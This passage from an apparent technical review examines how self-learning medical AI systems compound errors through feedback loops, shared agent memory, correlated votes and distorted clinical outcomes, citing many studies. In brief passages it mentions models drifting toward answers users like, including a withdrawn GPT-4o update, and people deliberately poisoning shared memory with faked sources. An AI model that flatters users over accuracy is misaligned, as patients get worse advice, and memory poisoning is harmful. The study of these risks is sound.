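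Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, work out how much human labelling is enough to keep such a process stable. In each round, people label H new examples, the current model labels S more, and developers train the next model on everything collected so far. The researchers track a bias, which can be any measurable tilt in the answers, such as how often the model diagnoses a viral infection. Let δ be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ from the bias in its training data. Then, however many rounds there are:

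total amplification ≤ ((H + S)/H) × δ

If the model supplies half the new labels, the tilt can grow to at most twice δ, and if it supplies 80%, five times δ. In general, the multiplier is 1/(1 − s), where s is the model's share of the new labels. The final error level in the memory model has the same form. Suppose δ is two percentage points. If a clinic's specialists label one new case in five, the tilt can reach at most ten points. If they label only one in 50, the limit is 100 points, which gives no protection.

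The bound assumes that the mix of questions does not drift over time, that δ does not grow as the data accumulate, and that the human-labelled cases are typical of the rest. The last assumption would fail if a specialist labelled only the easy cases.

In experiments, the size of δ made a large difference. Taori and Hashimoto trained an image classifier on pictures, half of which showed dogs. After many rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, its share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In another dataset, people had labelled 70% of those doing certain activities as women. The first model said "woman" 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds the figure was 97%. When a language model always searched for the most probable text, its repetition exceeded the estimated ceiling. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and δ is not guaranteed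 to stay small when text is generated this way.

That last result suggests a conflict in medicine between giving accurate answers and producing good training data. Suppose that two-thirds of patients with a certain complaint have a viral infection, the rest have a bacterial one, and nothing in the question distinguishes them. A model that always answers "viral" is right 67% of the time, but if its answers become training data, those data will include too few bacterial cases. A model that answered "viral" at random two-thirds of the time would preserve the proportions but be right only 56% of the time. Patients are better off with the first model, so the sensible solution is to give them its best answer without recording that answer as a diagnosis.

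The usual accuracy figures may not show that errors are compounding. In Veprikov and colleagues' mathematical model, the difference between a system's predictions and the data can shrink toward zero as the data fill up with earlier predictions. The system then appears to improve because the operator is increasingly scoring it against its own answers.

### What remains untested in medicine

Very little of this evidence comes from medical advice. The hospital-records agent in Xiong and colleagues' study answered database questions, which have exact answers, and did not recommend treatment. *MSM-Mem* (2026), which presents a memory for medical agents, lists as a risk that one incorrect entry could later amplify an error, but does not measure this. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a viewpoint article about medical AI that trains on its own records, also calls the danger theoretical. The successful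 tests of medical agents do not show whether errors would compound in medical advice, because the tests had an answer key, which limits compounding.

The runs were also short. Wang and colleagues used 500 training tasks per agent, and Xiong and colleagues used at most about 2,400. A busy clinical service could exceed either number within weeks. By the formula for a growing memory, a system with a high k would still be far from its final error rate after that many tasks.

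Stronger models may compound errors less, because they make fewer and may be better at rejecting bad entries. Qwen3-Coder-Next's small loss from storing its rules is encouraging, but GPT-5.5's decline is less so. None of these studies used the leading models of late 2026, and they mostly tested single agents. In a team where each specialist has its own memory, an error might stay in the nephrologist's memory or spread to the endocrinologist's through the shared discussion.

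Researchers could measure this fairly directly by planting a few known errors, such as the rule about halving the metformin dose, in the memory of a team of medical agents and letting the team answer several thousand questions without an answer key. Specialists could then count how many new entries repeated each error and check whether deleting the original made any difference. Until someone does this, a clinic that lets its system store its own answers has no good estimate of k and has to rely mainly on the gate.

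## Agreement among agents as a test of what enters the memory

A multi-agent system could store an answer in memory only when its agents agree on it. This check takes little extra computation, because several agents answer each question anyway, and it needs no answer key. It resembles hospital practice, where a second doctor's agreement counts as evidence. The check works well if the agents make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

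### Five agents and a yes-or-no question

Suppose five agents consider whether a patient can start metformin, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least three of the five are right 94% of the time. All five are right on 33% of questions (0.8⁵) and wrong on 0.03% (0.2⁵), so if the memory stored only unanimous answers, about 0.1% of them would be wrong.

If all five agents share one judgement on half the questions, perhaps because they run on the same model, they are no more accurate on those questions than a single agent.

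| | Independent errors | One shared judgement half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94% | 87% |
| All five agree | 33% | 66% |
| Unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 15% |

The majority's accuracy falls by only seven percentage points, but unanimous answers are now wrong about 150 times as often. In this example, storing only unanimous answers would be slightly worse than storing every majority answer, because 15% of unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 13% of all majority answers. This happens because the vote splits only when the agents judge independently, which is also when the majority is most reliable. Real agents agree more often on easy questions, so unanimity is usually more informative than it is here.

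The correlation between two agents' errors is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example it is 0.5. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting as a way to make business software extremely reliable, uses the same formula for the majority. It concludes that a majority vote of 11 agents, each wrong 5% of the time, would make only 3.4 errors per million even with a correlation of about 0.99. The algebra seems to contain a mistake, because the paper's own formula gives an error rate of nearly 5% at that correlation. Even a correlation of 0.0001 would add five errors per million.

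### How often language models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Giving every agent a more accurate model may therefore reduce errors but make agreement among the agents weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

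The same researchers also used models to judge other models' answers. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake, so the judges overrated models weaker than themselves. A system in which one model approves another's memory entries has the same weakness.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where n is the number of models and r the average correlation:

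effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

By this measure, nine models are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time. People disagree about many of these sentences, so some of the "errors" are debatable. But with a correlation of 0.39, 13% of unanimous answers in the five-agent example would still be wrong.

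The strongest evidence for using agreement comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), in which four models from different families solved problems without seeing one another's work. On 30 competition mathematics problems, Liu used their agreement to choose among 12 candidate solutions from a single model and got 57% right. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 got 37% right. The four models' wrong answers varied, and the four never all gave the same one on that competition or the next year's.

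However, all four agreed on a wrong answer for 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions on a broad test of knowledge. On the science questions, the answer the models agreed on was right only slightly more often than the single model's vote, and the difference could be chance. Medical questions probably resemble these tests more than they resemble competition mathematics. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that get it wrong always agree with each other.

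Correlations between pairs of models can also make a panel look safer than it is. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that on open-ended questions, the kind doctors mostly ask, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as pairwise correlations implied. Voting can't produce the right answer when every model is wrong. On multiple-choice versions, the models almost never all failed together, presumably because with so many models at least one picks the right option.

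### When medical agents agree

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested a medical system that draws eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, the system retrieves evidence and asks again, for up to eight rounds. All eight answers agreed in the first round on 59% of MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On two other medical tests, 17.7% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The invented 15% was therefore fairly realistic for a model of this size. But on a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

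Better models will make fewer of these unanimous errors. A model of the same size trained for medical reasoning got only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers wrong. Agreement among eight answers from one model is also unusually weak evidence that they are correct, since they share every gap in the model's knowledge. But many medical systems have the same weakness because they run all their "specialists" on one model.

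Later agreement was less reliable. When the system needed four rounds to agree, it was wrong 58% of the time. Those questions were probably harder, but the prompt for later rounds also instructed the model to move toward a more certain answer. If the gate counts votes at all, it should count those cast before any discussion.

*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined such discussions in 14,400 cases across six medical multi-agent systems. In 98% of cases, agents repeated their initial views instead of looking at the evidence again. In 29%, the final answer gave too much weight to an agent's role, such as "senior specialist". In 5%, the group overruled a correct minority. A language model did most of the auditing and flagged more faults than human experts did, so the true rates may be somewhat lower. The researchers advise clinicians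 to treat unanimous AI advice as a hypothesis that a person still has to check.

Wang, Wang and Yang also tried to make agreement more informative by challenging it. Their system searched for documents that contradicted the unanimous answer, then showed them to the model and asked the question eight more times. The majority answer changed in 14% to 27% of cases where the unanimous answer was wrong, depending on the test, but in only 3% to 6% of cases where it was right. Irrelevant documents had almost no effect, so the content of the evidence mattered.

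Discarding every answer that the majority abandoned would help only a little as an entry gate. It would reduce the share of the system's unanimous MedQA answers that were wrong from 13.4% to about 11% or 12%. A stricter version also checked whether the eight explanations supported one another. It kept 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9% of those were wrong. The researchers had to set its threshold using questions with known answers, so even this gate needs some ground truth.

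### How errors travel between agents

How the agents are arranged also affects whether one agent's error reaches the final answer. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on web research, finance, software and other tasks outside medicine. They report "error amplification" of 17.2 when agents worked separately, 7.8 when they debated as equals, 5.1 when debate was combined with a coordinator, and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

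These figures estimate the extra computing work caused by failures of coordination, so they do not mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The share of failed tasks rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent. The system joined the separate agents' outputs together without a vote. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, amplification did not significantly predict performance. The study gives some support to having a coordinator check the work, but it did not test using agreement to decide what enters the memory.

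A coordinator can also be a weak point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted the messages between agents. Teams of equals completed 53% of their tasks, but teams arranged in a chain or a hierarchy completed only about 3%. In a team of equals, the correct information could still arrive by another route. In the metformin case, if the Summarizer miscopies the eGFR, the stored summary will be wrong even if every specialist read the value correctly. Storing the specialists' original answers beside the summary is therefore safer.

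### How a shared memory produces agreement

Suppose all five agents search the same library, which contains the false rule about halving the metformin dose. Each agent retrieves the rule and recommends half the dose. Their unanimous answer then enters the memory as though five agents had confirmed the rule, when they had all read the same sentence. As the memory fills, agents that once judged independently may increasingly make the same judgements.

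Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, studied teams of six agents that wrote claims to a shared memory over six rounds. The researchers invented all the facts, so they knew which claims were false and which agents had copied others. Another agent then answered questions from the memory alone. When the memory held a false claim and no competing true one, this agent repeated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. When the memory held both a false claim and a competing true one, the agent gave only the false version 15% of the time and both versions another 29%. A medical agent would also have its training and its documents, so it should resist false claims better.

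The researchers then stopped the six agents from reading the memory. With Claude Opus 5, the number of claims the agents put forward fell by about three-quarters, but false entries only fell from 28 to 27. Reading the memory had mostly led the agents to agree with claims already in it. The system stored every claim in this test, so the extra agreement could not affect which claims entered the memory. It could under a gate that counts votes, but the researchers did not test one.

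*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that groups of agents were most likely to adopt one another's false memories on ambiguous and specialized topics, and many clinical questions are both. One precaution is to have some agents answer with the memory switched off and count only their votes when deciding what to store. These agents would still share any errors in their weights.

### What MedZERO lets into its memory

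*MedZERO* (2026) is the most careful attempt so far to use agreement in place of a medical answer key. It is a training method, not a clinical service, and it changes the model's weights as well as storing facts. An agent called the Examiner writes medical questions, each with a set of answer options and some short facts, such as "severe kidney disease rules out metformin". A second agent, the Reasoner, answers the questions with the help of a medical database and web searches. Each round of training has four steps:

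1. The Examiner practises writing questions near the limit of the Reasoner's ability. Its facts go into a temporary store. The Reasoner can retrieve facts from earlier batches but none from the current batch, so no fact can serve as evidence for the question it came with.
2. MedZERO deletes the temporary store.
3. The improved Examiner writes new questions and facts. The Reasoner answers each question nine times without seeing the options, and another model matches each answer to an option.
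4. If the most common option received between 30% and 80% of the usable answers, MedZERO trains the Reasoner on the question and adds its facts to a lasting store.

Any learning system would do well to keep the two stores apart, because this lets agents try out a doubtful lesson without making it permanent. The rule against self-support is also useful, but it blocks only the shortest loop. A false fact that entered the lasting store in the first round can still influence the Reasoner's answers in the second, and so affect which new facts are stored.

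The band from 0.3 to 0.8 measures consensus, not correctness. If seven of the nine answers agree (0.78), the facts go into the lasting store even if all seven are wrong. If all nine agree, MedZERO discards the question as too easy, along with its facts, however well established they are. The band was designed to find questions useful for training. MedZERO doesn't score the facts separately, because the score depends only on the answers to the question they came with.

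MedZERO's developers compared four ways of filling the lasting store. The scores are averages over five exam results.

| What entered the lasting store | Number of facts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from questions in the band | 2,599 | 33.46% |
| Every candidate fact | 5,014 | 29.83% |
| Nothing | None | 26.48% |
| A random selection of the same size as the first | 2,599 | 22.71% |

Selective storage scored higher than storing everything, with about half as many facts. It is harder to explain why storing a random half of the facts lowered the score when storing all of them raised it by more than three points. The random half may have been an unlucky draw, and the published comparison gives only one figure for each policy.

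The comparison suggests that the band picks out useful facts, but not that the facts are true. The developers audited several hundred questions for faulty answer options, such as two that meant the same thing, but the audit did not cover the stored facts. The model was also small and still got about two-thirds of the answers wrong. The developers acknowledge that errors can accumulate, because wrong evidence or a biased selection could put lasting mistakes into the store. They also say that MedZERO should not be used for diagnosis or treatment decisions.

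### Gates that check the evidence

Other entry gates ask where a claim came from. Li and colleagues tested several of them on the same teams of agents. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Condition for storing a claim | False claims admitted | True claims admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A cited source supports it and no visible source contradicts it | 67% | 53% |
| A language model approves it | 47% | 44% |
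| Two sources support it, not counting near-copies | 25% | 11% |
| An authoritative type of source supports it | 12% | 35% |

To slow compounding, a gate must admit a larger share of the true claims than of the false ones, and only the last gate did. But it relied on the label attached to each source. When the researchers labelled a reworded copy of a false claim as an official document, the agent that answered from the memory repeated the falsehood 70% of the time. A medical system could do better by checking that the cited passage appears in a current guideline or drug label.

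Zeng and colleagues found that models often leave out a condition when they apply a new guideline, so a rule could cite the right page and still be broader than the source supports. Requiring a citation also excludes some of the most useful lessons, such as which antibiotics fail in one clinic's patients. If a published source does exist, the system could often retrieve it directly instead of relying on a stored lesson.

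Provenance can show that five apparent confirmations all go back to one case, but not whether independent sources are right. Li and colleagues tested a gate that had a perfect record of who had copied whom. It rejected every copy, but when a second source independently supported a claim, it admitted 95% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones.

Qi, Xu and Li (2026), in *When Not to Write Memory*, tested a gate that treats observations as one piece of evidence if they share a source, prompt or tool. They applied it to 120 possible lessons from their own project's records. Only 3% of the lessons it let through were unsafe to store, compared with 37% under a simpler check of source and scope. But the gate sent 69% of the 120 to a person, while a plain rule that sent on every lesson without independent support was about as safe and sent only 49%. The researchers also had people review 133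 lessons from outside coding agents. None was safe to store automatically, not even the 11 that had passed an automatic check.

An expiry date limits how long a bad entry can do harm. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes recording which version of an entry is current, where it came from and who may read it. A clinic might set a note on local antibiotic resistance to expire after six months and a note on a drug after a year, which is roughly how long a typical drug recommendation in NICE's COVID-19 guidelines lasted. A new rule based on existing entries should take the earliest expiry date among them, because otherwise an old error would get a later date each time a model rewrote it.

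People may also contaminate a memory deliberately, and none of these gates reliably stops someone who can fake sources or repeat a false claim through several agents.

### What clinician sign-off costs

A clinician who reads each entry before the system stores it can bring knowledge that the agents lack, but checking takes time. If a system proposes 200 entries a day and each takes five minutes to check, the work takes nearly 17 hours a day, enough to occupy two clinicians full time. At the same pace, the 2,000 notes in Ren and colleagues' system would take 167 hours. A gate like the one Qi and colleagues tested, which referred 69% of entries, would still leave 11.5 hours of checking a day for the system with 200 daily entries.

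Reviewers also disagree. Two people independently sorted the 133 lessons from coding agents into "store", "reject" and "needs review", and agreed on only 59% of them. They mostly disagreed about whether to reject a doubtful lesson or mark it for review, and they never both chose "store", so the disagreement was less dangerous than it sounds. The answer under review can also mislead a clinician. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, despite the doctors' earlier training in AI. Reviewers should probably write down their own answer to the case before they see the system's, which would take longer than five minutes.

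A clinic could reduce the work by requiring sign-off only for rules, which affect more patients than single cases do. If 20 of the 200 daily entries were rules, checking them would take an hour and 40 minutes. The system could log the other 180 where its agents cannot retrieve them. Agreement would still help set priorities, because a split vote is a reasonable sign that someone should look at the question. The clinic should also check a random sample of unanimous answers, since reviewers who see only disputed ones will miss the errors that all the agents share.

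A clinician may be able to compare a rule with a guideline in five minutes. If no guideline covers the case, the clinician may need a later blood test or the patient's next visit to find out whether the answer was right.

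## Missing and misleading feedback in medicine

A learning system needs feedback on whether each answer was right. In medicine that feedback often comes late or never, and the system's own advice can distort it. For example, if the system advises against metformin for a man with an eGFR of 43 and his doctor prescribes something else, nobody will know how he would have done on metformin.

### Five sources of feedback

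A clinic without an answer key could collect five kinds of feedback. The delays below are rough.

| Feedback | Delay | Cases it covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient outcomes | Days to years | Patients whose results reach the clinic's records | Treatment and chance affect the outcome too |
| Clinician acceptance | Minutes | Most answers that lead to a recorded decision | Doctors ignore some good advice and follow some bad advice |
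| User approval | Seconds, or until the next survey | Users who choose to respond | Users reward answers they like |
| Follow-up questions | Seconds to minutes | Conversations that continue | A user may object to a correct answer |
| Expert audit | Days to weeks | Usually a small sample | Experts see only what is in the record |

Patient outcomes matter most, but one patient's outcome is weak evidence of whether an answer was correct. Metformin rarely causes lactic acidosis, even in patients who should not take it. If the system wrongly allows metformin at an eGFR of 26, the patient will probably show no harm, and the system could store its answer as a success.

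Medical records miss many outcomes. Davis and colleagues caution that their count of readmissions at Vanderbilt may have missed patients who went to a different hospital. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that recorded outcomes also depend on which tests doctors order and what they write down. For example, lactic acidosis goes unrecorded if nobody measures the patient's lactic acid.

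Even a large clinic may have too few patients to detect the effect of better advice on their health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool, built on GPT-4o, that checked their notes during the visit and warned of possible errors. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among these clinicians. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 24,000 answered calls in each group. If an update to an AI system harmed patients by an equally small amount, the harm would be just as hard to detect.

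Clinician acceptance comes much faster. But when Penda's staff audited an earlier version of the tool, they found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct and usable advice. Timing can be one reason, since clinicians in later tests were uncomfortable changing a plan they had already explained to the patient. A system that counted every rejection as an error would learn to stop giving some of its good advice. Acceptance is no more reliable as a signal, because wrong suggestions from a language model can mislead doctors.

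Acceptance can also improve for the wrong reason. During the Penda study, the share of visits that triggered one of the tool's most serious warnings fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians were improving. They may also have learned what to write in their notes to avoid a warning, and the number of warnings alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

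Every clinician who had the tool and answered the survey said it improved their care. They may have been right, but such uniform approval doesn't help a learning system find its wrong answers. Patients are less able to judge, and a man who wants metformin may well prefer a wrong "yes" to a correct "no". Ratings can even make a model worse, as with a 2025 update to GPT-4o that OpenAI soon withdrew.

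Follow-up questions are hard to interpret as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled users' messages in 109 general conversations with chatbots. Later messages usually contained some feedback, but praise was rare, and users sometimes gave it because the chatbot had complied with an improper request. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none. A current model would presumably do better.

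The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about. They compared these rewrites with fresh answers that the same model wrote without seeing the complaint. An automatic judge scored both against the original answers:

| What the judge saw | Rewrite beat the original | Fresh answer beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the complaint | 89% | 81% |
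| The question only | 61% | 86% |

Revising an answer to satisfy a complaint can make it a worse answer to the original question. In medicine, this could happen when a patient keeps pressing for a drug that the system was right to refuse. Silence is also ambiguous, because a patient who stops asking may be satisfied or on the way to hospital.

Expert audit comes closest to ground truth but covers the fewest cases. Penda's staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the earlier version and found no harmful advice in 99; the other had too few notes to judge. That result is still compatible with a true rate of harmful advice of up to about 3%, or 30 visits a day in a network that sees 1,000 patients daily.

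A language model could audit far more cases, but it might be too generous. In the main study, treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's assessment and by 13% in the physicians' assessment. GPT-4.1 may have detected improvements that the physicians missed, or it may have shared the preferences of GPT-4o, which comes from the same company. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a similar method for medical imaging, in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports so that the operator can compare them with an AI's predictions. The paper warns that the extracted diagnoses may be wrong.

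### When good advice looks wrong

Suppose a system flags 1,000 hospital patients who each have a 40% risk of kidney injury. Their doctors give them fluids and stop drugs that strain the kidneys, so only 200 develop it instead of 400. The operator then retrains the system on the new records, in which patients like these have a 20% risk. If the system only flags patients whose risk is above 30%, it stops flagging this group. Doctors then stop taking the extra precautions, and the risk returns to 40%. The next retraining picks up the higher risk, and the cycle repeats. Every second version therefore results in 200 avoidable injuries per 1,000 such patients, even though each version fits its training data correctly.

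Doctors can distort the data in this way without any AI. *Predicting acute kidney injury at hospital re-entry* gives the example of a doctor who recognises a high-risk patient and prevents the injury with extra fluids. The record then links a high-risk history to a healthy outcome. Testing the model on other patients' records would not reveal the bias, because those records contain it too.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens if an operator keeps retraining. Let ρ be the risk that the current version reports, and h(ρ) the share of patients who fall ill once doctors have acted on it. If each version learns only from the latest patients, then:

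next reported risk = h(ρ)

A higher reported risk leads to more treatment and less illness, so h falls as ρ rises. In the example with 1,000 patients, doctors either treated everyone or nobody. If they instead adjust their efforts gradually, so that h(ρ) = 0.4 − 0.5ρ, the reported risk goes from 40% to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, and settles at about 27%. If doctors react so sharply that the slope of h is steeper than −1 where the risk would settle, the reported risk ends up swinging between two values.

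The problem remains after the value settles at 27%. That is the risk after the treatment that the warning prompts, while the risk without treatment is still 40%. A doctor who takes 27% as the untreated risk may decide that the patient needs less care. Liley and colleagues also show that treating patients according to the settled value does not generally prevent as much illness as the same resources could.

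In another of their examples, a score shows that a drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. The next version of the score underestimates the drug's danger. A question-answering system that learned from outcomes could stop warning about metformin in the same way, because patients with failing kidneys would have stopped the drug before it harmed them.

In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the problem with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from two American hospital systems. In one simulation, they retrained a death-prediction model about once a year and set it to catch 90% of deaths. They assumed that only 5% of its correct warnings saved a life. After one retraining, the model's specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) fell from 44%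 to 27%. They also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly rated as safe died of neglect, so successful treatment may not explain the whole fall.

When one model helps save lives, it can also make the data less useful for training another. According to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the published version of the study, a new model for predicting deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if a kidney-injury model had already been in use. Preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some of the deaths that the new model needed to learn from.

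A good system can appear to get worse even if nobody retrains it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose warnings raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. The apparent share of correct warnings differed from the true share by about 65%, although the model's accuracy had not changed. An operator who trusted the apparent figure might withdraw a useful model or try to repair it with bad data.

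### When bad advice comes true

Bad advice can corrupt the data in the opposite direction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts who will survive on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9% chance, and the hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose chance is above 10%. These patients then die without it, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital will not find out that it could now save some such patients.

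*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this kind of loop with data from about 31,000 intensive-care stays in Boston, using models that predicted which patients would die. In the worst case, doctors believed every false alarm and switched the patient to palliative care, causing the death the model had predicted. The models initially flagged 20% of survivors wrongly, and that rate rose as the researchers updated them. In one test, false alarms multiplied while the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, barely changed.

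A regularly updated model did much better than one that never changed when there was no feedback loop, but worse when there was one. Small updates based only on the newest cases increased false alarms fastest. The increase was slower when the model was retrained on all the data, including the original records, or when the simulated doctors trusted the model less. These results are some of the most direct evidence against online learning in medicine, although real doctors would not follow every false alarm, and not every wrongly flagged patient would die.

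In a second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), Adam, Chang and colleagues looked for ways to limit the damage. Updating more often made little difference as long as the operator kept all the old data, but it did more harm if old data was dropped. More complex models deteriorated faster because they were better at learning the false labels.

On a set of credit records, none of the three detection methods tested did better than chance at finding the corrupted labels afterwards. Random mistakes tend to look out of place, but these labels are consistent with the model that produced them. The recorded outcomes can hide the decline for the same reason, as in Veprikov and colleagues' model.

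The simulated hospital models mostly changed only about once a year, so updating infrequently does not by itself make a system safe. It does give the operator time to find out what happened to patients and to remove doubtful cases before the system learns from them.

### Answers that return as evidence

A question-answering system could corrupt its own evidence in a way a risk score cannot, because doctors can copy its words into a patient's record. Suppose the system wrongly recommends half the usual dose of metformin for the woman with an eGFR of 26, and her doctor pastes the advice into her notes. Six months later, another doctor asks about her treatment, and the nephrologist agent retrieves the note. The note looks like a clinician's independent judgement, so the system may repeat the advice with more confidence.

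This is an inference, since none of these studies tested a question-answering system in this way. Vaid and colleagues offer the nearest support, warning that data altered by a model's use can stay in patient records permanently.

Deleting the false rule from the system's memory would leave the note in place. A frozen system that reads patient records could have the same problem, because the notes may contain its earlier answers. The error would mostly be limited to one patient, unless the system drew general lessons from the notes.

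The clinic could mark pasted text as the system's own and stop the agents from treating it as evidence. But the mark would disappear if a doctor retyped the advice, and a strict filter would also hide notes that a doctor had carefully checked.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to withhold the system's advice for some randomly chosen patients and learn from what happens to them. Liley and colleagues call these patients a hold-out set. In the kidney example, the set would need about 370 high-risk patients to measure the 40% risk to within five percentage points. About 74 more of these patients would fall ill than if their doctors had received the warnings. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding advice becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on it as part of normal care.

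A hospital could instead randomise whole wards or clinics, but Balcarcel and colleagues point out that such trials are expensive and can take several years. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* says that even a shorter trial typically lasts at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date.

Another option is to compare patients just above the threshold for a warning with otherwise similar patients just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this method to models that change after deployment, if the changes are rare or gradual. The method needs no randomisation, but it is most informative about patients near the threshold, and a system that writes free-text answers may not have a threshold.

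Causal correction tries to work out what would have happened without the advice. Ansari and colleagues' formula amounts to:

true risk of flagged patients = observed risk + (share of all patients saved by the advice) / (share flagged)

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients and the system flags 1,000 of them, of whom 200 (20%) fall ill. If the advice kept another 200 of the flagged patients from falling ill, their risk without the advice would have been (200 + 200)/1,000 = 40%.

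The operator cannot easily know that the advice saved 200 people. They have to estimate the effect of treatment from records in which sicker patients usually get more of it, and nobody can check whether the records include every reason for treating them. The correction worked well in simulations, but it handles only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient or visit. It would need a lot of adaptation to handle a paragraph of advice about metformin.

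Expert-labelled samples suit question answering better, because a specialist can judge the advice without waiting for the outcome. But the system's answer can sway the specialist, so Adam and colleagues recommend taking a random sample of patients and recording clinicians' opinions before and immediately after they see the prediction. A clinic could then measure how often the system changes clinicians' minds, and leave doubtful cases out of the next update. Recording two opinions doubles the effort per case, and disrupts the clinic's work if the sample is large.

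Leaving every patient the model flagged out of the new training data takes less work, and it was the most effective method in both of Adam and colleagues' hospital simulations. But it discards correct warnings as well as false ones, so the only new deaths the model can learn from are those it failed to predict.

The most cautious remedy is to learn only from cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but these are not typical of all patients. Suppose that 100 patients come in with abdominal pain, doctors scan 30 of them, and 15 turn out to have appendicitis. The other 70 do not have it and recover at home. A system that learns only from the scans will estimate that 50% of such patients have appendicitis, when the true figure is 15%.

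Confirmation also helps less with outcomes than with diagnoses. A hospital can confirm that a patient avoided kidney injury, but the system can still learn the wrong lesson if its own warning prevented the injury. Vaid and colleagues regard diagnostic models as immune to this particular distortion because treatment cannot change what was already wrong with the patient when the doctor asked. A system could therefore learn fairly safely from a scan that shows appendicitis, but much less safely from the fact that a patient on metformin stayed well.

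A clinic may collect only a few hundred confirmed diagnoses a year. It would have to divide them between teaching the system and testing it, because the system cannot be tested fairly on a case it has already learned from.

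## Testing each new version before release

A clinic that sets aside some of its confirmed diagnoses for testing can use them in a release gate, a test that a changed version of the whole system must pass before it goes live. An entry gate checks one new lesson at a time, so it can miss problems that arise when fifty new lessons and a revised prompt are used together. The simplest release gate runs the old and new versions on the same questions and releases the new one if it scores higher. That rule lets through many updates that do nothing and some that do harm.

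### Why a higher score is not enough

Suppose the clinic tests each version on 200 questions, and an update has no real effect. Some answers will change anyway, because a language model's output is partly random. If 20 answers switch between right and wrong, and each is equally likely to go either way, the new version has a 41% chance of scoring higher. When it does, its score will be about two percentage points higher on average. An operator who released every version that scored higher would release about four out of ten useless updates.

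Trying several candidates and keeping the best makes this worse, because the winner is chosen partly for its luck on those questions. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured the problem with conventional prediction models. On 12 clinical tasks, 20% of the updates that the simple rule accepted brought no improvement on data held back from the start. Small gains were the least reliable. In five collections of medical and other tasks, between 38% and 64% of the accepted updates that gained half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4% of those that gained more than two points.

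Sunaryono's own gate splits the labelled cases into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third. It then rotates the parts and repeats the process. It accepts the update only if a pessimistic estimate of the gain exceeds a set minimum. None of the updates it accepted on the clinical tasks was a false improvement. But the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and the advantage was not statistically clear across sources.

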